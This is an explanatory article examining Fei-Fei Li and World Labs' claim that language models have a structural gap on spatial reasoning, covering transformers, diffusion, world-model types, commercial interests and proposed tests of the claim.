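# Spatial intelligence as an AI research agenda and its claim of a structural gap in language modelling

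## What language models, video models and world models predict

Spatial intelligence is the ability to perceive, reason about, move through and act in three-dimensional space over time. It is also the name of an artificial intelligence research agenda, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the company World Labs, that aims to build systems with this ability. The agenda is based on the claim that language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fall short on space because text is a one-dimensional string of symbols and the spatial world has a different structure. On this view, more data and larger networks alone would not solve the problem. Much of the dispute over this claim depends on what a given model takes in and what it learns to predict.

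### Predicting the next token

In the technical sense, a language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model assigns a probability to each possible next word: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program then picks one word at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A chatbot writes its answer this way, one piece at a time.

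Language models take in and produce text as tokens. In English, a token is usually a word or part of one. Other languages split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers it can add and multiply.

During training, the network receives a stretch of real text, assigns probabilities to the next token, and incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the text continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. An algorithm then slightly changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. A network that completes "The square root of 4 is"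 correctly has learned a little arithmetic, and Jurafsky and Martin argue that models acquire much of their knowledge of the world this way. Developers add later stages of training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason through problems with checkable answers, but it still outputs probabilities for the next token.

### How a transformer moves information between tokens

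Most current language models are transformers. *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) describes the design as a stack of blocks, each with two stages. First, attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Then a small network processes each vector separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention.

The weights in that average depend on the tokens themselves. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of token *j* by multiplying them entry by entry and summing, and a function called softmax rescales the results so that the weights add up to one. The output at position *i* is then

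aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector of token *j* and αᵢⱼ is the weight on it. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), works through the sentence opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". When the network builds its vector for "it", it puts high weights on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either. A language model draws only on earlier tokens here, because the later ones are what it has to predict. Large models stack dozens of such blocks, and the vectors come to carry more context with each one.

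Plain attention ignores the order of tokens. On its own, it would lead a transformer to treat "herbivores eat plants" and "plants eat herbivores" as the same set of three tokens, so designers add a position encoding that marks each token's position. Attention also takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with every other. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the comparisons, which matters a good deal when the input is pictures or video.

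### Images as tokens

A transformer can process any input represented as a set of vectors. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into square patches, flattened each patch's pixel values into a list, and multiplied that list by a learned matrix to get one vector, or token, per patch. They then fed the sequence of tokens to a standard transformer as if the patches were words. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens.

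A multimodal language model joins such tokens to text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, an existing image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a single trainable matrix maps them into the language model's word-vector space. The language model then processes them along with the user's text. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, which also merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. The Qwen team first trained only this connector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens, and later on longer inputs. The model receives video as sampled frames, with a text timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames.

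The compression can be severe. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, 4,096 in all. Averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, along with whatever information the encoder's attention has mixed in from the rest of the image.

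Such a model usually still learns to predict text. In the common recipe that *LatentLens* (2026) describes, the training loss covers only the caption tokens, each predicted from the image and the preceding words. The loss does not require the model to reproduce the image or to work out how the scene would look from the other side. Newer models differ in how they incorporate vision. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 was trained natively on interleaved text, images and video, instead of having vision added to a finished text model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares two versions of Gemma 4, one with a separate image encoder and one without.

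### Making a picture out of noise

Most image and video generators rely on diffusion, which *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, traces to work by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. Training begins by ruining pictures. A program takes a clean image x₀ and blends in random noise ε, a little more at each step, until only noise remains. At step *t* the mixture is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

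where ᾱₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the steps go by. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and it learns to predict the noise. Its penalty is the squared difference between the noise it predicted and the noise the program added.

To make a new picture, the program runs the process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, the network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and they repeat. The original procedure takes about 1,000 steps, though *DiffuSE* (2025) notes that later methods need far fewer. In a text-to-image model, the prompt is also an input at every step, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, so each round of denoising pulls the picture toward the description. Unlike a language model, which fixes one token before moving to the next, this process forms all regions of the image together, and the coarse layout generally settles before the fine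 detail. Many systems run the process on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final result back into pixels.

A video model can denoise all the frames of a clip jointly, or it can generate one frame and then use it as context for the next. World Labs' model, Atlas, works frame by frame. Its announcement, *Atlas* (2026), describes a transformer that processes a sequence of images, text, camera poses (the position and orientation of a camera in space) and depth maps. The transformer generates each new element from the earlier ones by gradual denoising, so one network can combine sequential prediction with diffusion.

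### Inductive bias

Countless rules fit any finite set of examples, so which one a network learns must depend on something besides the data. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model that makes some solutions easier to learn than others.

A familiar example is the convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition before transformers. It slides a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) explains that this design assumes that pixels close together matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Once such a network has learned to detect the rim of a cup in the top left corner, it can detect the rim at the bottom right with no extra examples. A network with separate weights for every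 location would have to learn to detect the rim again in each place.

According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a model needs less data and copes better with new cases when the assumption built into it agrees with reality, but may struggle to fit even its training data when it doesn't. On a paper form, for instance, ticking the top box means something different from ticking the bottom one, and a network that treats the two ticks alike loses the information about which box was ticked.

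The patch-based transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues dropped most of these assumptions. Only the cutting of images into patches and an adjustment for images of a different resolution reflected the fact that images are two-dimensional, so the model had to learn from scratch which patches lie next to which. This made it less accurate when training data were limited. Trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Trained on about 303 million images, the largest transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same collection, and it used about a quarter of the computing time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their evidence is for image classification with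 hundreds of millions of training examples, and they caution that choices other than the architecture can also affect training efficiency.

### Actions, states and observations

Caption models and image generators can work without acting on anything. For systems that do act, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, an essay by Li and the World Labs team published in June 2026, starts from a loop that reinforcement learning textbooks have used for decades.

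In a simple example, a robot arm faces a table with a cup on it. The robot is the agent. The state is the complete description of the situation, including the cup's position, shape and weight, how slippery its base is, how much coffee it holds, and how fast everything is moving. The robot receives only an observation of the state, in this case a camera image, which may not show the coffee level or a handle hidden behind the cup. The robot then takes an action, such as a push. The cup slides or tips over, which changes the state, and the camera provides a new image that the robot can use to choose its next action.

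This loop is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that an observation can leave out part of the state, as it did with the handle and the coffee. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The probability that state *s′* follows when an agent takes action *a* in state *s* is written p(s′ | s, a), and the probability that state *s* produces observation *o* is written p(o | s). The agent has a rule for choosing actions from its observations so far.

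A world model is a model of some part of this loop. World Labs traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Definitions still vary, even among close colleagues. In the Stanford HAI interview *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Li describes a world model as a system that builds an internal representation of an environment and uses it to predict what happens when someone acts there. The June essay also counts video generators that accept no actions and robot controllers that output only actions. This broader definition is more useful for comparing research programmes. It covers any model that represents or predicts the state of an environment, what is seen of it, or how it responds to actions.

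### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs sorts world models by their output. A renderer outputs observations as pixels for people to look at. Given a photograph of the cup and a request to move the camera to the left, it returns a picture of the cup and its handle from that side. The test is whether the picture looks right. A renderer need not store the cup's height or the position of its handle, and two pictures from the same model may show both differently. Text-to-video models are renderers, and so is Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. World Labs gives the example of a generated drone shot over a city whose buildings look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive between them.

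A simulator outputs the state of a scene in a form that other software can measure and compute with. Given the cup and a push of a certain strength, it returns where the cup ends up and whether it has tipped over. The cup needs the right scale as well as a convincing surface, or it will behave wrongly when something hits it. World Labs places its product Marble in this category. Marble turns text, images or video into a 3D environment made of Gaussian splats, which are small semi-transparent blobs that together depict the scene, and collision meshes, which are surfaces that a physics engine uses to work out what touches what. A mesh gives the engine the cup's shape, but the engine also needs the cup's weight and friction to compute the effect of the push. World Labs acknowledges that 3D data with these physical annotations are far scarcer than the internet video used to train renderers.

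A planner outputs actions. Given the camera image and the goal of picking up the cup, it returns the movements that bring the gripper to the handle, close the gripper and lift the cup. World Labs calls this in many ways the inverse of rendering, because a renderer takes actions as input and outputs observations. Some planners test possible movements in a simulator before choosing one, while others convert the image directly into a command. Current designs include vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on multimodal language models, and world action models, which are built on networks that also predict future video or world states.

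These labels describe a system's function and don't specify its architecture. A transformer that predicts tokens becomes a planner if its tokens stand for motor commands, and a diffusion model can produce depth maps as well as pictures. One system can also have more than one function. Atlas renders new views of a scene and can also estimate the scene's geometry and output it as Gaussian splats. World Labs expects the three functions to merge eventually because drawing the cup, predicting its fall and reaching for it require largely the same knowledge of the cup.

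## What the proponents claim, divided into parts that can be tested

Li is a Stanford professor who built ImageNet, which helped make modern image recognition possible. In early 2024 Li founded World Labs with Justin Johnson, a former doctoral student in Li's lab, and the 3D graphics specialists Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner. They have since argued for the company's approach in interviews and essays, and their argument has changed somewhat.

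### How the argument developed

Li, Johnson and Casado (2024) discussed how the company's plans differ from language modelling on *The Frontier of Spatial Intelligence with Fei-Fei Li*, a September podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *The Future of AI is Here*, Video Highlight's summary of the conversation, the argument began with the claim that multimodal language models represent everything in a one-dimensional form, which suits text but may suit space badly, so a model of space should have three dimensions at its core. The speakers also contrasted language, which people generate and which has no physical structure of its own, with the world, which obeys physical laws.

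Li's *From Words to Worlds* turned this into a research programme in November 2025. It described language models as "wordsmiths in the dark" and said that world models still needed a training objective as simple as next-token prediction, architectures beyond current multimodal language models and video diffusion, and ways to extract spatial information from ordinary images and video, which are abundant but two-dimensional.

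Li gave the shortest version of the claim later that month in *After LLMs* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview. Li said that generative models would share many components, but that the three- and four-dimensional world (the fourth dimension is time) has "a level of structure that is fundamentally different" from a one-dimensional generative signal.

By June 2026 the emphasis had moved from the shape of the signal to the world the signal represents. In the taxonomy essay, World Labs wrote that the physical world "runs on a different substrate" from language. The essay describes language as an abstraction of the world and pixels as a projection of it, while geometry, physics and dynamics are the world itself. It therefore ranks simulators as the most consequential kind of world model, although renderers sell better and robots get more attention.

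Atlas followed in September. On 12 November, at the robotics conference CoRL, Li proposed a candidate for the missing training objective. In a Chinese transcript of the talk, 智东西's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026), Li compares the next-token prediction of language models with next-view prediction, in which a model receives a camera pose and predicts what the camera would see from there. Li showed the result on Stanford's Main Quad. From two photographs, Atlas generated a plausible but nonexistent quad with arcades. From 33 photographs, all taken at ground level, it largely reproduced the real one and could show it from the air. The field has not settled on this or any other method for building world models, and Johnson explained why in TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026), an interview released the same day as Atlas.

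### The commercial interest

The people who make this argument earn money if others believe it. World Labs had raised about $1 billion when the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. World Labs (2026) announced the agreement on 28 September. AMD announced completion on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026), and World Labs cofounder Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president.

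Others involved in the argument have also had a financial stake. Martin Casado, who hosted the 2024 conversation, was an early investor in the company, according to the podcast notes for *Fei-Fei Li* (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025). AMD, which sells computing power, had invested in two funding rounds through its venture arm before the purchase, according to its *Investing in World Labs*. The Latent Space interview promoted the newly launched Marble and ended with an appeal for job applicants. In it, Johnson said that spatial data would be a good way to use the new computing power coming online.

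Li had worked on computer vision for two decades before World Labs existed, so her conviction predates her financial stake in the company. Outside World Labs, the best-known proponent of world models is Yann LeCun, who favours a different method and runs his own start-up in the field (Fortune, 2026).

### The world's signal differs in kind from text

Li's argument combines four claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. The most basic is that the spatial world gives a learner a different kind of signal than text does.

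Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute but doesn't settle much. A sentence is a string of symbols, unlike a room, but a string can describe a room to any precision. Many 3D programs, for example, save a mesh as a text file that lists the coordinates of its corners. The important difference must therefore be in what a network can easily learn from each signal.

On that reading, the claim can be tested. Scenes follow rules that hold whatever the scene contains. For example, when a camera slides to the left, nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones. If Li is right, a network with such rules built in should need far fewer examples to learn about scenes than a network without them, but the rules should give no advantage on text. If a general-purpose network learns scenes and text about equally well without built-in rules, the difference exists but engineers can ignore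 it.

Text also has more structure, and is more constrained by the world, than Li's description suggests. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet", so a model that predicts the verb has to track a structure other than word order. And although people generate text, much of it describes the world, so a recipe that has water boil in the freezer is wrong because of physics.

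The founders sometimes also argue that language is a narrow and lossy channel. A Latent Space host calculated that a person talking nonstop for 24 hours would produce only about 215,000 tokens, far less than the eyes take in. This argument is about quantity. If narrowness were the only problem, adding images and video to the training data would solve it, and there would be no structural gap.

### Flattening space into tokens makes simple tasks hard

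In the November 2025 essay, Li wrote that multimodal language models and video diffusion models usually cut their input into one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens, "which makes simple spatial tasks unnecessarily difficult". Li's examples are counting the different chairs in a short video and remembering what a room looked like an hour ago.

If a camera pans past a red chair to a window and back, the chair appears in two separate parts of the token sequence, and the model has to work out that both show the same chair. A model that organized its tokens by their location in the room would store both views in one place. Li claims only that a sequence model has to do extra work to count the chairs, not that it can never count them. The questions are how much extra work this takes and whether it still makes a noticeable difference for a larger model.

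Researchers could test Li's claim by training two networks of the same size on the same video and changing only how the tokens record position. If the claim is right, the spatially organised network will count and remember better, and it will keep that advantage as both networks grow. The claim would matter much less in practice if the advantage disappeared with scale, as the convolutional network's advantage over the patch-based transformer did in the image classification experiments by Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

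The test of whether a model can recall a room it was shown an hour earlier needs a further control. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, the number Gemma 3 uses for an image, an hour of video comes to 921,600 tokens. A model might fail because it has dropped the tokens for the room to save memory. A fair test would therefore also give the model the few frames that show the room. If it then answers correctly, the failure was due to storage and had little to do with the one-dimensional order of the tokens.

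### Current multimodal language models are weak at space

The claim that current models perform poorly on spatial tasks is the easiest to check and goes out of date fastest. In November 2025 Li wrote that multimodal language models had "some basics of spatial awareness", but that the best of them "rarely perform better than chance" at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating objects. Li added that they could not navigate mazes, recognise shortcuts or predict basic physics.

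Models that regularly score well above 25%, the chance level on questions with four possible answers, would refute the strong wording. The weaker claim, that models are worse than people, would be refuted only if a model matched human scores on questions that nobody can answer from the wording alone. Li's criticisms of other systems are already dated. The same essay criticised AI-generated videos for often losing coherence after a few seconds, and less than a year later World Labs was offering up to a minute of video from Atlas.

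Low scores alone can't establish a structural gap. A model may have seen too few spatial examples, or its image encoder may have discarded the detail needed for the answer. It may also have learned only to predict captions, which seldom include details such as a cup standing 40 centimetres from a lamp. To separate these causes, researchers can train a weak model on a large collection of spatial data without changing its design. If it rises to human level, data was the problem. If it stalls while a differently built model keeps improving with the same data, Li's case is much stronger.

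### New kinds of model are needed

Li's conclusion that spatial intelligence "demands entirely new approaches" doesn't follow from the other claims. One transformer could learn both text and space even if they differ deeply. Today's models could also be weak at spatial tasks for reasons that more training would fix.

World Labs wrote that its goals for Atlas required a departure from the standard architectures of both language and video models. But in the same announcement it described Atlas as "a blend of ideas from modern LLMs and video models" and said that Atlas can use the engineering tricks that speed up both. The main novelty is that every image and depth map in the sequence comes with a camera pose, so the network receives each picture together with its place in space. This is a real change, but a smaller one than "entirely new" suggests.

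World Labs' published comparisons test the change only in part. In one, human raters chose which of two videos better followed a requested camera path, and they preferred Atlas to five rival models between 75% and 94% of the time. But Atlas received the path as exact camera positions, while the rivals received a description in words, and World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The result shows that precise camera input is useful for controlling a camera, but not how well the rivals would have done with the same input.

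Another test measured 3D reconstruction on seven datasets. Atlas had an average relative error of about 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialised models. That is impressive for a model that also generates images from text, but the test did not include any language-based models.

A better test would compare a spatial model with a multimodal language model that had the same data and computing budget, on tasks that neither was trained on. A clear win for the spatial model would support Li's conclusion. It would count against her conclusion if a language-based model caught up through more spatial training or, to a lesser extent, if one succeeded by calling a 3D program as a tool. World Labs also reports that Atlas gained new abilities each time the team increased its size and training compute, but this favours Atlas's design only if the alternatives gain less from the same increase.

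### What the proponents do not claim

Li rejects the view, found in some press coverage, that world models are a replacement for language models. In the Latent Space interview, Li called spatial intelligence complementary to linguistic intelligence and expected the two kinds of model to work together in many uses. When a host asked whether language models would have to go completely, the founders said no and pointed out that Marble itself takes text as input. Johnson added the practical reason that people like to give instructions in words. A year later, in a conversation with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, at CoRL, Li still held that frontier language models and specialised models each have their strengths, according to 智东西.

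The founders also do not claim that their models understand physics. One of the hosts had noticed stone arches in a Marble scene and wondered whether the model understood what holds an arch up. Li was "pretty sure" that it did not understand this in the human sense, but thought this did not matter for present uses. Johnson agreed about film backdrops, but an architect who plans to build the arch needs the forces to be right.

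Li guessed that a language model trained on enough astronomical data would predict orbits accurately but still not arrive at Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Johnson's explanation was that people find such laws by acting, noticing when results differ from what they expected, and revising their theories. He thought this was largely separate from whether a model works with language or with space. If he is right, a spatial model could also predict every orbit and miss the law, so this failure is poor evidence for a gap between language and space.

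### Where Li and Johnson differ

The two founders hold slightly different views. When Li said in the Latent Space interview that language and space differ fundamentally, Johnson argued for what he called "pixel maximalism". He said that people take in written language through their eyes, as marks on objects in the world. Converting a page into tokens discards the font, line breaks and arrangement of the words, which sometimes matter, whereas a picture of the page keeps them. Pixels are therefore the more general form, even if turning text into images for a model to read may be inefficient.

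Both positions criticise text tokens, but they imply different research programmes. Li separates language from the spatial world, whereas a pixel maximalist sees text as one more thing that a camera can see, so a single visual model might handle both. Pixel maximalism also fits awkwardly with the June 2026 essay, which treats pixels as a mere projection of the world and places the real structure in 3D geometry. Following Johnson's remark would mean training on as many images as possible, while following the essay would mean focusing more on getting geometry and physics into the model, and Atlas does some of each.

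They also disagreed about sequences. Li expected world models to bring architectures "beyond sequence to sequence", in which a network takes in one series of tokens and produces another. (The machine-made transcript splits this remark between the two speakers, but Johnson's reply objects to it, so it was almost certainly Li's.) Johnson thought there was some confusion here, because a transformer is a model of sets, and only the position encoding gives its tokens an order. He wanted to keep attention and whatever else works.

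Atlas came out about nine months later. It is a transformer that processes a sequence, so it looks more like what Johnson predicted. Li could reply that each picture in the sequence now has a position in space, which is the sort of structure Li had asked for.

### The argument from human and animal minds

Li often supports the claim with the history of life. The TED talk *With Spatial Intelligence, AI Will Understand The Real World* (Li, 2024) begins in the oceans of 540 million years ago, before any animal had eyes. In the Latent Space interview, Li compared those 540 million years of perception with at most half a million years of language, a ratio of about a thousand to one. On this view, people underrate spatial skill because the hard parts of it evolved long before they were born.

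The comparison with evolution is weak evidence about machines. Natural selection and network training are very different processes, so an ability that took a long time to evolve may be quick to train. Humans developed arithmetic after language, but computers could do arithmetic long before they could produce fluent prose. Language models also learned to write fluently without visual input, so machines need not acquire these abilities in the order that animals did.

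Newborn animals are a better example. Li described watching young animals in Africa that had to get moving within minutes of birth or be eaten by lions. They have had no time to learn from experience, so evolution must have wired in much of the skill, which is the animal counterpart of an inductive bias. An engineer could object that evolution was a very long training run, and that a large network might acquire similar wiring from video. The network would then have the structure Li wants without anyone designing it.

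The historical examples in Li's essay vary in strength. A sentence or two can convey Eratosthenes' measurement of the Earth, which Li listed among the discoveries that text alone cannot capture. The sun's angle differed by about 7 degrees between two cities, roughly a fiftieth of a circle, so the circumference is about fifty times the distance between them. Watson and Crick used metal models to work out the structure of DNA, so that example fits the process of discovery better than the result. Picking up a mug, which Li mentioned in the interview, is a stronger example because the fingers have to match the mug's shape and position as they move, and a spoken description is too coarse to guide them.

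Li also cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that there are several kinds of intelligence. Li dated the theory to the 1960s, but Gardner published it in 1983 in *Frames of Mind*, which lists seven intelligences, including linguistic and spatial. Many psychologists doubt that the seven are as separate as Gardner proposed, because people who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial ones.

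Brain research gives Li firmer support. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed it in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). The brain regions that respond to sentences show little activity while people do arithmetic or solve logic problems, and some patients who have lost almost all language can still do sums and play chess. Much human reasoning therefore does not depend on language, which fits Li's description of two complementary abilities. The parallel with machines is loose, however, because a language model is a general network rather than a copy of the brain's language regions. It trains on what people wrote after they had done their thinking, and it may develop mechanisms for more than grammar.

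An older experiment poses difficulties for both sides. In *Spatial knowledge and geometric representation in a child blind from birth* (1981), Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke studied a blind girl aged two and a half. After walking from one object in a room to each of two others, she could go directly between those two along a path she had never taken. This required knowing the lengths of the familiar paths and the angle between them. Blindfolded sighted children and adults could also do it.

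A small set of experiments with one blind child is enough to show that a person can know the geometry of a room without ever having seen one. This counts against the view that spatial intelligence has to come from pixels. It doesn't show that text is enough, because the child learned by walking. But her sensations reached her one after another, and she still worked out a layout that she could use in a new way. Serial input was no obstacle for a learner with the right machinery, and in a network that machinery could come from the design or from the training.

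## How three-dimensional structure differs from a sequence of words

The blind child's sensations came one after another, as words do, so arriving in sequence doesn't distinguish space from language. If the two differ in kind, the difference must lie in what the sequence is about and how tightly its parts constrain one another.

### What a scene has that a string lacks

The distances between points in a kitchen limit one another. If the chair is 1 metre from the table and the table is 1 metre from the door, the chair can be at most 2 metres from the door. In a string, the only distance between two symbols is the number of symbols between them, and it often means little. For example, moving "however" from the start of a sentence to the end changes many of those distances but hardly changes the meaning.

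Solid objects also move rigidly. Suppose a 3D program describes the chair by 10,000 points, which takes 30,000 coordinates, and someone pushes the chair across the floor and turns it. All the coordinates may change, but the distances between the points do not, so six numbers describe the movement, three for the shift and three for the turn. A system that has learned this rule can work out where every point has gone from the new positions of any three that don't lie on a straight line. Words in a text rarely constrain each other this tightly. Changing "chair" to "chairs" may require changing a verb and a pronoun, but most of the page stays the same.

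In a three-dimensional scene, near surfaces hide far ones. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* illustrates this with the 2012 stereoscopic 3D conversion of *Titanic*. A viewer who freezes a frame gets an impression of depth, but if Leonardo DiCaprio has his back to the camera, the viewer can't walk round him to see his face. The hidden parts of a scene still exist. A cup behind a cereal box still holds its coffee, and a model that has lost track of the cup will draw an empty table when the camera comes round. A character in a novel can also return after an absence, but the novelist can bring the character back anywhere, while the cup has to be where it was unless something moved it.

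One scene also has any number of views. In *Time to look beyond language models*, Li points out that there are infinitely many ways to turn the three-dimensional shape of a cat into a flat image, depending on the angle, the posture and the background. The shape of the cat and the positions of two cameras determine where each visible point appears in both pictures, and the same formula works for a cathedral or for an object nobody has seen before. Li's claim of a difference in kind is most convincing here, because many sentences can report that the cat is on the mat, but no general formula turns one paraphrase into another.

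### What a photograph loses

A simple version of the formula for a camera is

image height = object height ÷ distance

with the image height in units of the camera's focal length. A chair 1 metre tall and 4 metres away has an image height of 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. A scale model of the same chair, 0.25 metres tall and 1 metre away, also comes out at 0.25. The two outlines in the photograph are identical, and nothing in them shows which is the real chair.

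Moving the camera distinguishes the chair from the model. If the camera slides 0.2 metres to the right without turning, each object shifts left in the picture by 0.2 divided by its distance in metres. The chair, 4 metres away, shifts by 0.05, and the model, 1 metre away, shifts by 0.2. Someone who measures a shift of 0.05 can therefore divide 0.2 by it to get a distance of 4 metres, then multiply that distance by the object's height in the picture, 0.25, to get a real height of 1 metre.

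This only works for someone who knows how far the camera moved. If the chair were a quarter of its size and a quarter as far away, and the camera had moved only 0.05 metres, both pictures would look the same as before. Photographs alone can therefore reveal the proportions of a still scene, but no number of them can reveal its size. Finding the size requires other information, such as a measured camera movement or an object of known height. Knowing that kitchen chairs are about a metre tall would be enough, and a language model could learn that from a furniture catalogue.

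Johnson's case for pixels over text tokens works for a printed page, but a picture of a room loses depth and everything hidden behind the furniture. Critics of the structural gap claim can argue against Li that a model trained on flat camera images also has to infer the third dimension, so it is odd to blame only language. World Labs partly concedes the point when it separates states from observations, since photographs and sentences are both observations. But a known and very regular process connects photographs to the state, which gives them an advantage over sentences.

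### What flattening does to neighbours

Suppose a model cuts each video frame into a 32-by-32 grid of patches and reads them row by row, like words on a page. Each frame becomes 1,024 tokens. A patch and its right-hand neighbour are consecutive, but the patch directly below comes 32 tokens later, and the same patch in the next frame comes 1,024 tokens later. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are also consecutive, although they lie at opposite edges of the picture.

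Flattening video into a sequence of tokens does little harm on its own. Tokens one row apart are always 32 positions apart in the sequence, tokens one frame apart are always 1,024 positions apart, and attention compares every pair of tokens regardless of distance. A position encoding that marks row, column and frame restores the information about which tokens were neighbours.

A moving camera is a bigger problem because no fixed offset in the sequence links two views of the same point. Suppose the picture of the chair and the model is one unit wide, so each patch covers 1/32 of a unit. When the camera slides to the right, the chair's shift of 0.05 equals 1.6 patches and the model's shift of 0.2 equals 6.4 patches. If the two pictures are consecutive frames, a point on the chair appears again about 1,022 tokens later and a point on the model about 1,018 tokens later. The offset depends on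 the point's distance, which the network also has to estimate. The offsets change again if the camera turns or moves forward, and a point that goes behind the table has no counterpart in the next frame.

Marking each patch's row and column doesn't solve this, because it gives the patch's place in the picture, not in the room. Li is therefore right that one- and two-dimensional token sequences make some spatial tasks harder. The difficulty is working out which tokens show the same place, as with the red chair in the panning video, so the number of dimensions is not quite the reason. Li cites an earlier World Labs model, RTFM, which attaches its stored frames to positions in space.

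The distance between related words also varies in language. The noun that "it" refers to may be two words back or forty, and language models routinely identify the right one from grammar and meaning, whereas matching two views of an unfamiliar wall may require estimating its depth and the camera's movement at the same time.

### A day of talking and a few minutes of video

The argument from bandwidth is simpler. The Latent Space host estimates that a person talking nonstop for a day, at 150 words a minute, would say 216,000 words. At 1,024 tokens a frame, video reaches 216,000 tokens in about three and a half minutes at one frame a second, or seven seconds at 30 frames a second.

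These figures measure the length of the signals, which is a poor guide to how much a network can learn from them. Thirty frames of a motionless kitchen contain little more than one frame. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, as opposed to the part that looks random to it. A rough way to estimate it is to plot a network's penalty during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. Animal photographs with randomly shuffled pixels have high entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, but a network learns no complex features from them. Finzi and colleagues also found that training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images does, the opposite of what raw token counts would suggest, and they use epiplexity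 to help explain why.

Chris Manning, a Stanford language researcher and one of the leads of the start-up Moonlake AI, defends the narrowness of language in Latent Space's *Moonlake*, an interview from April 2026. Manning argues that people designed language as an abstraction of the world, so each token has meaning. Calling someone a condescending professor, for example, sums up a great deal that a model working from pixels would need far more data to discover. Manning adds that people never process most of what reaches the eye. Manning hopes that working with such abstractions could reduce the data needed by a factor of 100,000, though this figure is not a measurement. Moonlake, which builds worlds with game engines, competes with World Labs.

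How much the missing detail matters depends on the task. "Condescending professor" may be all that a novelist needs, but a robot can't use it to locate the professor. Manning also answers the argument from evolution by pointing to chimpanzees, which have excellent vision and memory but fall far behind humans in planning and building. The comparison suggests that language adds a lot to a brain that can already see, but not that it could replace sight, since chimpanzees move through trees very well without language.

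### Sentences have hidden structure too

In "the keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with "cabinet" because grammar is more like a tree than a line. The same words can fit two different trees. "Old men and women" can mean old men together with women of any age, or men and women who are all old, depending on whether "old" attaches to "men" or to "men and women". A photograph can be ambiguous in a similar way, since it could show a chair or a scale model of one. Language models train on strings of words that don't come with these trees, and they still produce grammatical text.

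The things sentences describe also have structure. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* discusses the idea, which it attributes to Plato, Wittgenstein, Foucault and Eco, that language mirrors the structure of reality. If it does, a network could learn about the world by learning about text. Models trained only on text do learn some spatial knowledge.

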